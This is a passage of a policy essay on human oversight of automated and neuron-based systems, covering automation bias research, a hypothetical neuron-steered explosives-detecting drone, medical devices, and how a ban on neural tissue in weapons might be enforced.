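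Workload affects oversight because checking takes effort. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) concluded in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* that people monitor automation worst when other tasks compete for their attention, and that practice alone doesn't fix this for novices or experts. Extra work for rejecting a suggestion can have the same effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people AI suggestions for labelling images. Those who had to correct every error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A police force that requires a written report for each override but not for each approval should therefore expect fewer overrides.

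Interface design has produced some of the better results. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested screens that made people think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, but people liked them least, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. A custody officer could take a few minutes to record a provisional decision before seeing the computer's, but a Patriot crew would not have time.

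Accountability also helps. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer such errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. That supports naming the responsible officer, provided that the officer has the time and information to decide, since otherwise naming the officer mainly identifies someone to blame.

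Even a good overseer may lose skill without practice. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain the drop, but an officer who seldom decides a case unaided could plausibly lose the skill needed to overrule a machine.

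### When oversight excuses a bad machine

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that most of them assign people oversight tasks that the evidence suggests they can't do. It adds that such policies make faulty systems look respectable. An agency can buy a poor algorithm, assign an employee to oversee it, and blame the employee when the algorithm fails.

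Green would move the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify why it belongs in the decision at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as the policy assumes. The public and its representatives would then review that case. This is better than appointing an overseer first and discovering the error rate later. The officer is still needed, though, because a review done before the computer is used can't release a person whom the computer later wrongly detains.

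Police forces could gather the evidence Green asks for in custody work. Airport security services already insert fictitious images of weapons into the X-ray stream to see whether screeners notice them. A police force could similarly test officers in training on files whose correct outcome it knows, and measure how many wrong holds they reverse and how many correct decisions they change to wrong ones. The test should include files on which the computer gave no warning, since awareness training didn't fix errors in such cases. If the officers do no better than the computer alone, the force should not count their signatures as a safeguard.

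## What would oversight require of a drone steered by neurons?

Suppose an army buys a drone that finds explosives by smell. A biological sensor picks up chemicals, a neural culture turns the sensor's signals into directions, and an ordinary autopilot does the flying. When the culture's firing matches a pattern that the decoder associates with explosives, the drone raises an alarm. O-Circuit wants to build something close to this, though its goals end at finding the source. How much oversight the drone needs depends mostly on what happens after the alarm, and the army could choose among three designs:

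- **Search drone.** The drone is unarmed. An operator looks at each alarm and decides whether to send a bomb disposal team.
- **Veto drone.** Each alarm starts a two-minute countdown to a strike on the site, which the operator can cancel.
- **Unsupervised drone.** Each alarm triggers a strike at once.

These plain names are less likely to cause confusion than the official ones. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, people routinely mix up "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "autonomous" weapons.

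### What an alarm is worth

The figures in this example are illustrative and don't come from DARPA. Suppose 1 site in 100 holds explosives, and the detector is right 90% of the time both at sites with explosives and at clean ones. Among 1,000 sites, 10 hold explosives and the drone detects 9 of them. It also raises false alarms at 99 of the 990 clean sites. The share of alarms that are true is therefore

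$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} = \frac{9}{108} \approx 8\%$$

A detector that is "90% accurate" is wrong in 11 of every 12 alarms because clean sites are so much more common. For half its alarms to be true, it would have to raise a false alarm at fewer than 1 in 100 clean sites.

O-Circuit's second-phase target is over 90% accuracy, which DARPA defines as how reproducibly the system detects the chemicals on its list. The provisional plan is to present them one at a time. The programme has no target for how often the drone may raise an alarm in clean air. Even a correct detection may be a false alarm for a bomb, because ammonia, one of the explosives ingredients that DARPA suggests, also comes from farms and cleaning products.

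Location matters too. DARPA requires teams to report the distance between the true source and the place the system identifies, but sets no maximum. An error of ten metres would matter little to a disposal team with a dog, but it might make the veto drone hit the house next door.

### What the operator can handle

Suppose checking an alarm takes 60 seconds and each drone raises one every five minutes. One operator could handle at most five drones, and only by checking alarms nonstop. That operator would see 60 alarms an hour, about 5 of them true. The drones would also miss about one bomb every two hours, and the operator would not know because a missed bomb raises no alarm.

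Five is also too many in practice, because alarms don't arrive evenly spaced. If they arrive at random and $\rho$ is the share of the operator's time that checking would fill, the average wait before a check begins is

$$\text{wait} = \frac{\rho}{2(1-\rho)} \times 60\ \text{seconds}$$

The veto drone also has a deadline, so the operator must start the check within a minute of the alarm to finish in time. The last column of the table assumes the operator skips any alarm once it is too late to check it, which makes the best use of the time available.

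| Drones per operator | Time spent checking, with no deadline | Average wait, with no deadline | Strikes that go ahead unchecked, with a two-minute veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8 seconds | 2% |
| 2 | 40% | 20 seconds | 7% |
| 3 | 60% | 45 seconds | 13% |
| 4 | 80% | 2 minutes | 20% |
| 5 | 100% | keeps growing | 27% |

(With a window exactly two checks long, the unchecked share is $1 - e^{\rho}/(1+\rho e^{\rho})$.)

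For every 1,000 sites searched, the unsupervised drone would strike 99 clean sites. Five veto drones with one operator would strike about 27, even if the operator never misjudged an alarm. A real operator would do worse because of fatigue and automation bias. The search drone would strike none, and its backlog would only delay the disposal team.

The simplest improvement to the veto drone is to reverse the default, so that an unanswered alarm leads to no strike. A person would then decide on each strike, and a shortage of operators would delay strikes instead of causing deaths. Civil aviation limits workload more strictly. Under the US Part 107 rules for small drones, one person may not pilot more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver.

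### How a search drone can become part of a weapon

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the search drone. The veto drone would probably need approval from senior officials, because the exemption for supervised weapons that attack objects covers only the defence of bases, vehicles and vessels, and this drone searches for targets.

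An army could get around that distinction by sending the search drone's alarms to a separate armed aircraft. Neither machine would look like an autonomous weapon on its own, but together they would work like the veto drone. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that treating such a chain from sensor to strike as a single weapon system would require a new definition. It seems right for oversight to examine the whole chain.

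US policy may be moving from the first design towards the second. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine revised in April 2026. The doctrine foresees a shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

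The directive may also have changed. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defense secretary how he would limit the risks if the update shortened testing or reduced human judgment (Gallego, 2026). Shorter testing would be especially risky for a machine that needs more tests than an ordinary one.

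International rules would not fill the gap. In Geneva, the United States and Russia succeeded in removing a requirement that a person verify an AI-selected target before a strike, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post report. That requirement would have ruled out the unsupervised drone and, on any sensible reading, a drone that strikes unless a person vetoes it in time.

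### Duties before the drone flies

Oversight would require approving each culture individually. Regulators of drones and software mostly approve a design and then accept copies of it, but a neural culture has no copies. The rules for biological medicines offer a better model. Under section 610.1 of Title 21 of the US federal regulations, a manufacturer may not release a lot until it has passed its tests. A drone regulator could treat each culture as a separate lot.

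By the 3/*n* rule, the regulator would need to test a culture at about 300 clean sites without a false alarm to show that it raises false alarms at fewer than 1 clean site in 100. At about half a minute a site, the pace in this example, the test would take under three hours. The regulator would also need tests with explosives present, because a culture that never raised an alarm would pass the first test.

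The approval should cover the culture and its decoder as a pair. Harris and colleagues warn that an AI model trained on one organoid may not suit another. DARPA wants the sensor and processor in a module that teams can move between drones of the same model, so the approval should stay with the module when they move it.

**Pre-mission check.** Part 107 already requires the pilot to check the control links and power supply before take-off. Neural tissue also needs a functional test, with known chemicals and clean air. Suppose a culture's false-alarm rate has risen from 1% to 10% since approval. A test of thirty clean samples, lasting roughly 15 minutes, would produce at least one false alarm about 96% of the time. A healthy culture would also produce at least one in about a quarter of such tests, so the crew would need a rule for repeating them.

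The check must include the sensor. One questioner pointed out to DARPA that chemicals can bind irreversibly to smell receptors, so a sensor might still be reacting to a chemical from the last site. DARPA sets no minimum lifetime for the sensor but accepts replaceable modules.

### Duties during the mission

Conventional electronics should keep the drone inside a boundary and end the mission after a set time, whatever the tissue does. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2019/945 requires one class of civil drone to stay inside a programmed volume of airspace. For weapons, the US directive requires systems to finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must end it or ask the operator for more input. The time limit should also be shorter than the period over which tests have shown the tissue's performance to be stable.

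**One option is to add an independent sensor.** Suppose a conventional chemical detector is also right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently. If the drone raises an alarm only when both sensors detect a bomb, 1,000 sites produce 18 alarms, of which about 8 are true. The share of true alarms rises from 8% to 45%, and the operator's workload falls to a sixth. But the drone now misses about 2 bombs in 10, up from 1, so an army clearing a road might prefer to see every alarm with the second reading beside it.

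The gain from a second sensor disappears if both sensors make the same mistakes, for instance because fertiliser fools both. A camera or radar that detects disturbed soil would be more independent than a second chemical sensor. The directive requires weapons to be robust enough to minimise failures, but its policy section does not name a second sensor as the way to do this.

Even several agreeing sources can be wrong. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy movement, so he authorised fire. His men engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between sensors might have helped, but he opposes letting it make the decision. He also thinks autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places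 such as the open ocean, which gives some support for strict limits on where they operate.

The drone should **log the whole chain**: the sensor's signal, the stimulation, the firing, the decoded command and what the operator did. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but this doesn't apply to military use. The directive requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit. DARPA requires its teams to collect auditable data and to document their training methods and stimulation. That is a good start, but DARPA's requirements are for research and don't oblige anyone to keep a flight log.

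The log should contain the raw electrical signal as well as the spike count. Harris and colleagues explain that a stimulation pulse leaves an artefact that looks like a large spike, so software could count its own pulse as a response from the tissue. Sixty electrodes sampled 20,000 times a second, at two bytes a sample, produce about 8.6 gigabytes an hour, so storage is no obstacle.

**The operator needs a stop that leaves the drone safe.** One command must disconnect the tissue, cancel any pending strike and hand the drone to the autopilot, which can hover, return or land. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a stop that brings a system to a safe state. The EU drone regulation requires several classes of civil drone to have a predictable way to recover a lost radio link or end the flight with less danger to others.

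O-Circuit is meant for places where an enemy may jam the radio, so a stop command that depends on a signal is not enough. The drone should treat a lost link as an order to cancel the strike and return to base. An army may dislike this rule because it lets an enemy disarm the drone by jamming it, but without the rule, jamming would turn a drone whose strikes a human can veto into an unsupervised one.

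### Duties after a change or an accident

**Retesting after learning or replacement.** Harris and colleagues think any change to the organoid or the AI model in a clinical system would require revalidating the whole system. The directive requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. A culture also drifts by itself, so its approval should expire after a fixed period. Crews could slow this drift, but not stop it, by giving no training feedback during missions.

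Since 8 September 2026, the Pentagon has required a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. An AI-written update to the drone's decoder, which is conventional software, would need that approval, but a shift in the culture's firing would not, even though it could alter the drone's behaviour just as much.

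**Oversight would require naming the people responsible for the drone.** Under Part 107, a remote pilot in command is directly responsible for each flight. A neuron-steered drone needs at least three named people: the official who approved the culture, the commander who set the mission's limits, and the operator who decides how to respond to alarms. Otherwise, the operator could be held responsible for a defect that only the tester could have found.

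Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. This made clear who was accountable, but it did not prevent the mistake. A named operator who had to veto strikes by five drones would be responsible for strikes that nobody had time to check, so the commander who assigned the fifth drone should answer for those strikes.

### A medical device that adjusts treatment

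The same duties apply to an implanted pump in which living neurons set the drug dose, with some changes.

| Duty | For the pump |
|---|---|
| Approve each culture | The maker tests the culture that will go into the patient. Present cultures die within months, so the patient might need repeated operations. |
| Check before use | The pump tests itself every day while a conventional program controls the dose. |
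| Limit area and time | Fixed limits on each dose and on the daily total replace the boundary. |
| Independent sensor | A second sensor measures the drug's effect on the body. |
| Logs | The doctor can read them, and the patient's privacy needs protection. |
| Safe stop | The conventional program takes over, because no dose may be as dangerous as too much. |
| Retesting | The maker retests after learning or replacement, and the doctor reviews the settings if the illness changes. |
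| Responsible person | The doctor answers for the limits and the maker for the culture. |

Some of this is established practice. The international standard IEC 60601-1-10 covers devices that measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment automatically, and it provides for a fallback mode when something goes wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on such devices also discusses fallback modes.

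Harris and colleagues recommend bounded settings, safety interlocks and full logs when AI controls drug delivery to an organoid, and a clinician in the loop when an organoid system supports a clinical decision. A diagnosis can usually wait for a clinician, but some treatments are too urgent. An implanted defibrillator has to recognise a deadly heart rhythm and deliver a shock within seconds. According to a long-standing American Heart Association estimate, a person's chance of surviving cardiac arrest falls by about 7 to 10 percentage points for each minute without a shock or CPR, so even a one-minute wait for a doctor to answer the alarm would kill some patients.

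Let $p$ be the chance that an alarm is true, $D$ the harm that a delay causes when it is true, and $W$ the harm of acting when it is false. If a person's check would catch the false alarms, acting without one is better only when

$$pD > (1-p)W \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{D}{W} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

With the explosives detector, where 1 alarm in 12 is true, the harm of delay would have to be more than 11 times the harm of a mistaken action. A defibrillator could meet even that condition, because an unnecessary shock is painful but seldom fatal, while a patient who needs a shock and doesn't get one usually dies. The drone falls far short of it, because a buried bomb can normally wait a few minutes while people keep away, and a strike on a site with no bomb may kill whoever is there.

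Even when a bomb is about to go off, the drone could sound a siren without human approval, since a false warning does little harm, and leave the decision about force to a person.

When delay can kill, people have to make their decisions before and after the treatment. The doctor sets the limits, the patient agrees to them in advance, and both can review the log after each shock. The patient who accepts the risk of a wrong shock also benefits from a fast one, which is not true of people near a drone's target.

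Urgency is a reason to let a device act alone, but conventional defibrillators already do that, so it isn't a reason to build the device from neurons. A maker that wanted to use living tissue would have to show that patients did better with it, after counting the extra operations and retesting.

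## Could a ban be enforced?

A country could enforce a ban fairly well against its own police forces, hospitals and companies, because they mostly buy equipment openly and answer to courts. Enforcing one against another country's armed forces would be much harder. To prove a breach, an inspector would have to show that the cells are human, that they do the computing, and that no person decides before the machine acts. A laboratory test can show whether the cells are human, but the other two points depend on software that the machine's owner can change.

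### What an inspector would have to prove

A genetic test can quickly show whether the cells are human if the inspector gets a sample. Dying cells release DNA into the liquid around them, so even some used culture medium might be enough. Mixed DNA would need careful interpretation, because laboratories often grow human neurons alongside rodent support cells, and a technician's skin can leave human DNA in a dish of mouse neurons.

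An inspector could also use the same sample to find out where the cells came from. Laboratories already identify human cell lines by a short genetic profile. If cell banks registered these profiles, the inspector could match a culture to its line and look up what the donor had agreed to. This check would not work for unregistered lines, and the register would hold sensitive information about donors.

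Arms control has often relied on physical measurements. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. They argue that AI has no comparable test that experts would universally accept. Neural tissue is a partial exception, because inspectors can at least sample the processor.

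A sample cannot show whether the cells do the computing. As the dispute over *Doom* showed, it can be hard to tell whether the neurons or the surrounding software produced a command. An inspector could use a drug to stop the cultured neurons from firing, leave the encoder and decoder unchanged, and see whether the machine still performs.

An O-Circuit contractor would have reason to welcome that test, because the contractor has to show that the tissue generates the output. Someone evading a ban would want to show that it doesn't, and could load software that ignored the cells before the inspector arrived. The machine would then pass as an ordinary computer attached to a dish of cells.

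Lawmakers could get around this by banning living neurons anywhere between sensor and action, however little they contribute. Inspectors would then only have to trace the connections. But the ban would also cover a drone whose neurons merely detected a chemical while a chip did the steering.

Whether a person decides to strike can depend on a single setting, which controls whether an unanswered alarm leads to a strike or cancels it. An army could choose "cancel" for the inspection and switch the setting back the next day without touching the hardware.

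Hardware offers some evidence of whether a human approves each strike. If a drone has no radio link, nobody can be approving its strikes during the flight. A link proves much less, since it may carry only video. Duty rosters and logs would help more, because they could show, for example, that one operator was on shift for forty armed drones and so could not have checked every alarm. But the army keeps those records and can classify or falsify them.

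### Laboratories that look alike

A laboratory that tests epilepsy drugs on neurons may have the same incubators, electrode chips and frozen stem cells as one that trains neurons to steer a weapon. In Geo News' *Australian researchers teach brain cells to play 'Doom'* (2026), an AFP report, Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs says people have explored using the company's cultures for robotics, disease modelling and drug screening. Those uses differ mostly in their code.

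An inspector might struggle to distinguish ordinary university research from an early stage of weapons work. For example, FinalSpark quotes a University of Bristol researcher whose group tests perception algorithms for robots on the company's organoids.

There are also many places to inspect. A speaker at the Asilomar Conference said that "literally hundreds of labs" use brain organoids, and a participant attributed the growth partly to a move away from animal experiments. With remote access, the tissue and the machine it controls can be in different countries, and the technicians who feed the cells may see nothing unusual.

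The timing of inspections matters too. Suppose inspectors visit each laboratory at random, on average once every $\tau$ years, and a banned project lasts $T$ years. The chance of at least one visit during the project is

$$1-e^{-T/\tau}$$

If inspectors visit every two years on average, the chance of a visit during a six-month project, about the lifespan of one culture in a CL1, is 22%. The chance rises to 74% for a project as long as O-Circuit's first two phases, which total 32 months. Inspections are therefore more likely to catch programmes than single experiments, but only if the inspectors recognise what they see. A technician who learns of a visit in advance can kill a culture with bleach in minutes, destroying everything it had learned.

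### Rat and insect neurons

The easiest way around a ban on human tissue is to use another species, which O-Circuit already allows. Mouse cells' results on *Pong* and pole-balancing tasks suggest that a contractor would lose little by switching.

Switching to rats would bring in an animal research committee. Insects would often avoid even that, because such committees mostly oversee research on vertebrates.

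A ban limited to human tissue would still keep donors' cells out of weapons, which is a reasonable goal in itself, but it would do little to protect the people the weapons are used against.

The word "human" would also need a definition. Researchers routinely put human genes into mice, and most people would still call a mouse neuron with a few human genes a mouse neuron. Someone would have to decide how many human genes make a neuron human. A ban on "neural cells from any animal, including humans" would avoid both problems.

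### What weapons bans have achieved

| Agreement | How states check compliance | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No inspections; a state can complain to the UN Security Council | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Declarations, routine inspections, and inspections at another state's request | Parties destroyed all declared stockpiles by July 2023; Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
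| Protocol on blinding lasers (1995) | No inspections | Apparently no confirmed battlefield use of the banned weapon |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Yearly reports, and monitoring by campaigners | Parties destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines; five later left |

The laser protocol is the most encouraging precedent for an early ban. It probably worked without inspectors because armies gave up little and had their own soldiers' eyes to protect. Armies kept the lasers they valued most, such as range-finders. The Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser the same autumn that states adopted the protocol.

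A breach of a tissue ban would be harder to notice, though. A blinded soldier is evidence that someone used a laser, but a drone guided by neurons would leave the same wounds as one guided by a chip. Without the wreckage or a witness from inside the programme, outsiders might not learn of the breach.

A ban can be broken in secret when the equipment has peaceful uses and nobody inspects it, as happened with the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons, many of them at supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992.

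States spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. Companies that grow neurons could similarly object that inspections would expose their cell recipes and training methods.

Inspectors have a much easier task under the Chemical Weapons Convention. States declare their sites, and many chemicals leave residues that a laboratory can identify long afterwards. Even so, no state has used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another.

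The Chemical Weapons Convention's most useful feature as a model for biocomputing is its definition of a chemical weapon. The definition covers every toxic chemical unless a state has it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity suited to that purpose, so a newly invented poison is covered automatically. A ban on neural tissue in weapons could work the same way and cover rat and insect tissue as well as human tissue.

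An inspector, however, could learn very little from the number of tissue cultures. A tonne of nerve agent has no plausible medical use, but a weapon that computes with human tissue might need only one culture, and a hospital laboratory could have fifty.

The Mine Ban Treaty began after consensus talks in the CCW produced only partial limits on mines in 1996. Canada invited willing states to negotiate outside the CCW, and 122 signed a full ban in December 1997. In November 2026, states agreed only to "elaborate" an accord on autonomous weapons. Those disappointed by that agreement could try the same route.

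However, a treaty binds only the states that join it. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and five NATO members that border Russia left it between December 2025 and February 2026 because they felt threatened. A tissue ban would also be harder to monitor than the mine ban, because campaigners would have to find a software setting rather than a physical object they could count.

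### Limits on research

Neither human experimentation nor gain-of-function research, which can make a germ more dangerous or more infectious, is evidence that a global ban could work. The campaigner who wants biocomputers confined to research thinks they are, because countries have already coordinated on both.

Countries allow human experiments under conditions, mainly the participant's consent and an ethics review. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 prohibits experiments without consent and binds the states that join it. Judges at Nuremberg had set out the same principle almost twenty years earlier, but in between, the US Central Intelligence Agency began giving LSD to people without their knowledge. The agency destroyed most of the records in 1973. The rules changed what hospitals and universities do, but a secret state programme ignored the principle for years.

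The gain-of-function example is even weaker because no global ban exists. The United States stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses in October 2014 and replaced the pause with a review process in December 2017. The pause applied to federal money and didn't bind other countries.

Editing the genes of human embryos that will become children would have been a better example. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had done this, other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Yet even here coordination has been patchy. According to the Asilomar Conference, several bodies issued overlapping guidance and none had clear authority, and a participant said that few if any still give the topic regular attention.

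The limit that has worked best is probably the ban on growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Britain made it law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it in law or guidelines. The rule is easy to check because it sets a number of days, and in Britain a regulator licenses and can inspect the laboratories.

For decades, the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab didn't restrict scientists in practice, because they couldn't keep embryos alive that long. In 2016 two teams reached about 13 days, and in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer culture from its list of prohibited work. An early ban on neural tissue in weapons might likewise hold while the tissue has no military use and come under pressure once it does.

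The society's guidelines also cover brain organoids, but for work in a dish they only require researchers to report it. The guidelines had only three substantial revisions in 18 years, according to the Asilomar Conference. A simple limit like 14 days would be hard to choose for computing, because the danger depends on what the tissue controls, not its age.

### Points of control outside a treaty

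Many people handle the cells, machines and money before a biocomputer can control anything dangerous. Each could refuse or set conditions.

| Point of control | Who could act | Whom it binds | How a state programme could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor consent | Donors, ethics committees, cell banks | Anyone who uses those donors' cells | Recruit willing donors |
| Cell-line licences | Cell banks and suppliers | Customers who sign | Make its own line or use rat cells |
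| Vendors' terms of use | Cortical Labs, FinalSpark | Buyers and subscribers | Build its own machines or negotiate other terms |
| Cloud access | Companies that run the machines, and the countries where they are | Remote users | Keep the cultures in its own laboratory |
| Funders' conditions | Research agencies, charities, legislatures | Grant holders | Pay from the defence budget |
| Procurement rules | Legislatures, ministries, police authorities | That country's public buyers | Grant itself an exemption |
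| Export controls | Countries that make the equipment or cells | Exporters | Buy at home or from an ally |
| Liability | Legislatures, courts, insurers | Makers and operators | Rely on legal immunity |

### Cells and their licences

Some cell suppliers already restrict how customers may use their products. Fujifilm's *Terms of Use* grant buyers of its cell products a limited licence for internal research. The European stem cell bank EBiSC gives users access to its material for research.

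These terms would make it hard to sell a finished weapon containing the cells, but they might not stop anyone from developing one, because development is research. The suppliers could explicitly exclude use in weapons and detention, much as researchers want donors to consent explicitly to biocomputing.

Patents on the cells would do little to stop the US government from using them. Under American law, a patent owner can sue the government for compensation but can't get a court order to stop the use, and the same rule protects contractors who act with the government's authorisation. A government could also make its own cells from a soldier's donated blood, using the method for reprogramming adult human cells that scientists published in 2007.

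Because cultures die within months, cutting off supply would disable a purchased machine much faster than a conventional computer. This would be a serious threat to a police force that can't grow neurons, but an army with its own frozen stem cells could grow a mature culture in about 90 days.

### Terms of use and the cloud

The clearest contractual ban is in Cortical Labs' *End User License Agreement*, which covers the CL1. In the version online in April 2026, the company forbids unlawful or unethical uses, "including but not limited to creating autonomous weapons or other harmful technologies", but doesn't define an autonomous weapon. It also limits the licence to research and education. If a user breaks the terms, the company can end the licence, and the user must then return or destroy the materials as directed.

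A police force that used a CL1 to decide whom to detain would clearly break the agreement, since detention is neither research nor education. A medical pump would need explicit permission from both Cortical Labs and the regulators. But a contractor in O-Circuit could argue that its work complies, because the programme is research and its drone only follows a smell.

Probably only Cortical Labs could enforce the agreement. Disputes go to binding arbitration in Melbourne, where a victim or a campaigner would normally have no standing. The company could also agree different terms with a customer it wanted to keep. It may collect anonymised usage data, but the agreement gives it no right to inspect a customer's premises.

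The terms might even hinder an inspector, since they bar users from reverse-engineering the machine or disclosing the company's secrets to third parties without its consent. A law would have to override those clauses for official inspections.

FinalSpark lists no prohibited uses on its subscription page, though customers have to apply for access and their contracts may contain some. In 2024, it gave nine institutions free access for "Research Use Only" (FinalSpark, 2024). Its *Terms of Use* for a demonstration website, where a human organoid steers a virtual butterfly, limit the site to personal, non-commercial use and forbid "any misuse", but they don't mention weapons.

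Remote access is easier to control than sales because the machines stay with the provider. The hardware is also concentrated in a few places. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026), a weak source, reports that the 120 units planned for Melbourne are now running, in addition to the rack in Singapore. Cortical Labs supplied the machines for the Singapore rack, the data-centre company DayOne paid for the site, and the National University of Singapore's medical school grows the cells. Any of the three, or the government, could probably interrupt the service.

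Cortical Labs advertises its technology as available to "anyone". Providers could instead verify each customer's identity, ask what the output will control, and keep logs. They would need to ask because the neurons' firing alone won't reveal what the output controls. A customer could lie, but the provider would then at least have grounds to cut off access, and a prosecutor might have a case.

An army would have other reasons to avoid the cloud. It would have to trust a foreign company with its operations, and the drone would lose contact with its processor whenever an enemy jammed the link.

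### Money, procurement and exports

Public money pays for most neural organoid research, according to the Asilomar Conference, so funders have considerable influence. They could refuse grants for work on autonomous weapons and require laboratories to report any move from studying disease to controlling machines. Working groups at Asilomar also suggested that journals could ask for proof of ethics review and that professional societies could make compliance a condition of membership. But armies don't need to publish, and some funders, such as DARPA, are military.

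A funding ban also doesn't stop other funders from paying for the work. Since 1996 the US Congress has barred the federal health department from funding research that destroys human embryos. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research, including work on embryonic cells that the federal government wouldn't fund. Research funders in Europe could turn down every military project without affecting what DARPA funds.

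The US Congress could use one clause in the yearly defence spending law to forbid the use of neural tissue to control weapons, or to end O-Circuit altogether. It imposed a similar kind of restriction in 2019, when it prohibited the Pentagon from buying Chinese-made drones, with some exceptions. Such a clause would be one of the most effective ways to restrain an American programme, and it would not need agreement from Russia or China. But it would last only as long as Congress wanted, and it might be hard to win votes for it if a rival appeared to be ahead.

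Procurement rules are simpler for police and hospitals. A city council could refuse to buy any custody system that detains people without an officer's decision, and require the supplier to disclose any living components. Auditors and journalists can often obtain the contracts.

Export controls work best against countries that can't make the equipment themselves. Existing controls may already apply to some sales. EU rules, for example, can require a licence even for unlisted goods if they are meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo. To cover neural computers generally, governments could add them to the control lists they coordinate through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states. The group decides by consensus, so any member, including Russia, could block the addition.

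Controls on allies would probably be looser. Cortical Labs is Australian, and since 2024 Australia has largely lifted permit requirements for exports of controlled military and dual-use goods to the United States and Britain. DARPA welcomes foreign participants in O-Circuit if they comply with export control laws and other rules. The programme is unclassified, and DARPA expects that fundamental research can meet some of the programme's goals. US export controls generally don't apply to the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, so other countries may be able to read how parts of the system work.

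The controls would also have to avoid hindering medicine. Electrode chips and stem cells are everyday laboratory supplies, and requiring a licence for every shipment would burden thousands of harmless experiments. A rule based on the buyer and the intended use would do less harm, but it would depend on exporters to find out what the buyer really plans to do with the supplies.

### Paying for the harm

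Liability gives makers and operators a reason to comply even if they are never inspected. The EU's new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers software as well as physical goods. Courts may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. This would help someone injured by a machine whose maker says nobody can tell whether the neurons or the decoder caused the error.

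Armies have much more protection from lawsuits. US law bars most claims against the government over wartime combat, and contractors often have a defence if they built the equipment to the government's detailed specifications. A foreign family whose relative died in a strike would have little chance of winning compensation in court, and the threat of being sued would do little to deter the army.

In most democracies, people detained by a computer can ask a judge to review the detention, and the judge can order the police to explain who decided on it and when. If the police can't name anyone, that may be enough to prove a breach of the ban without testing the computer's cells.
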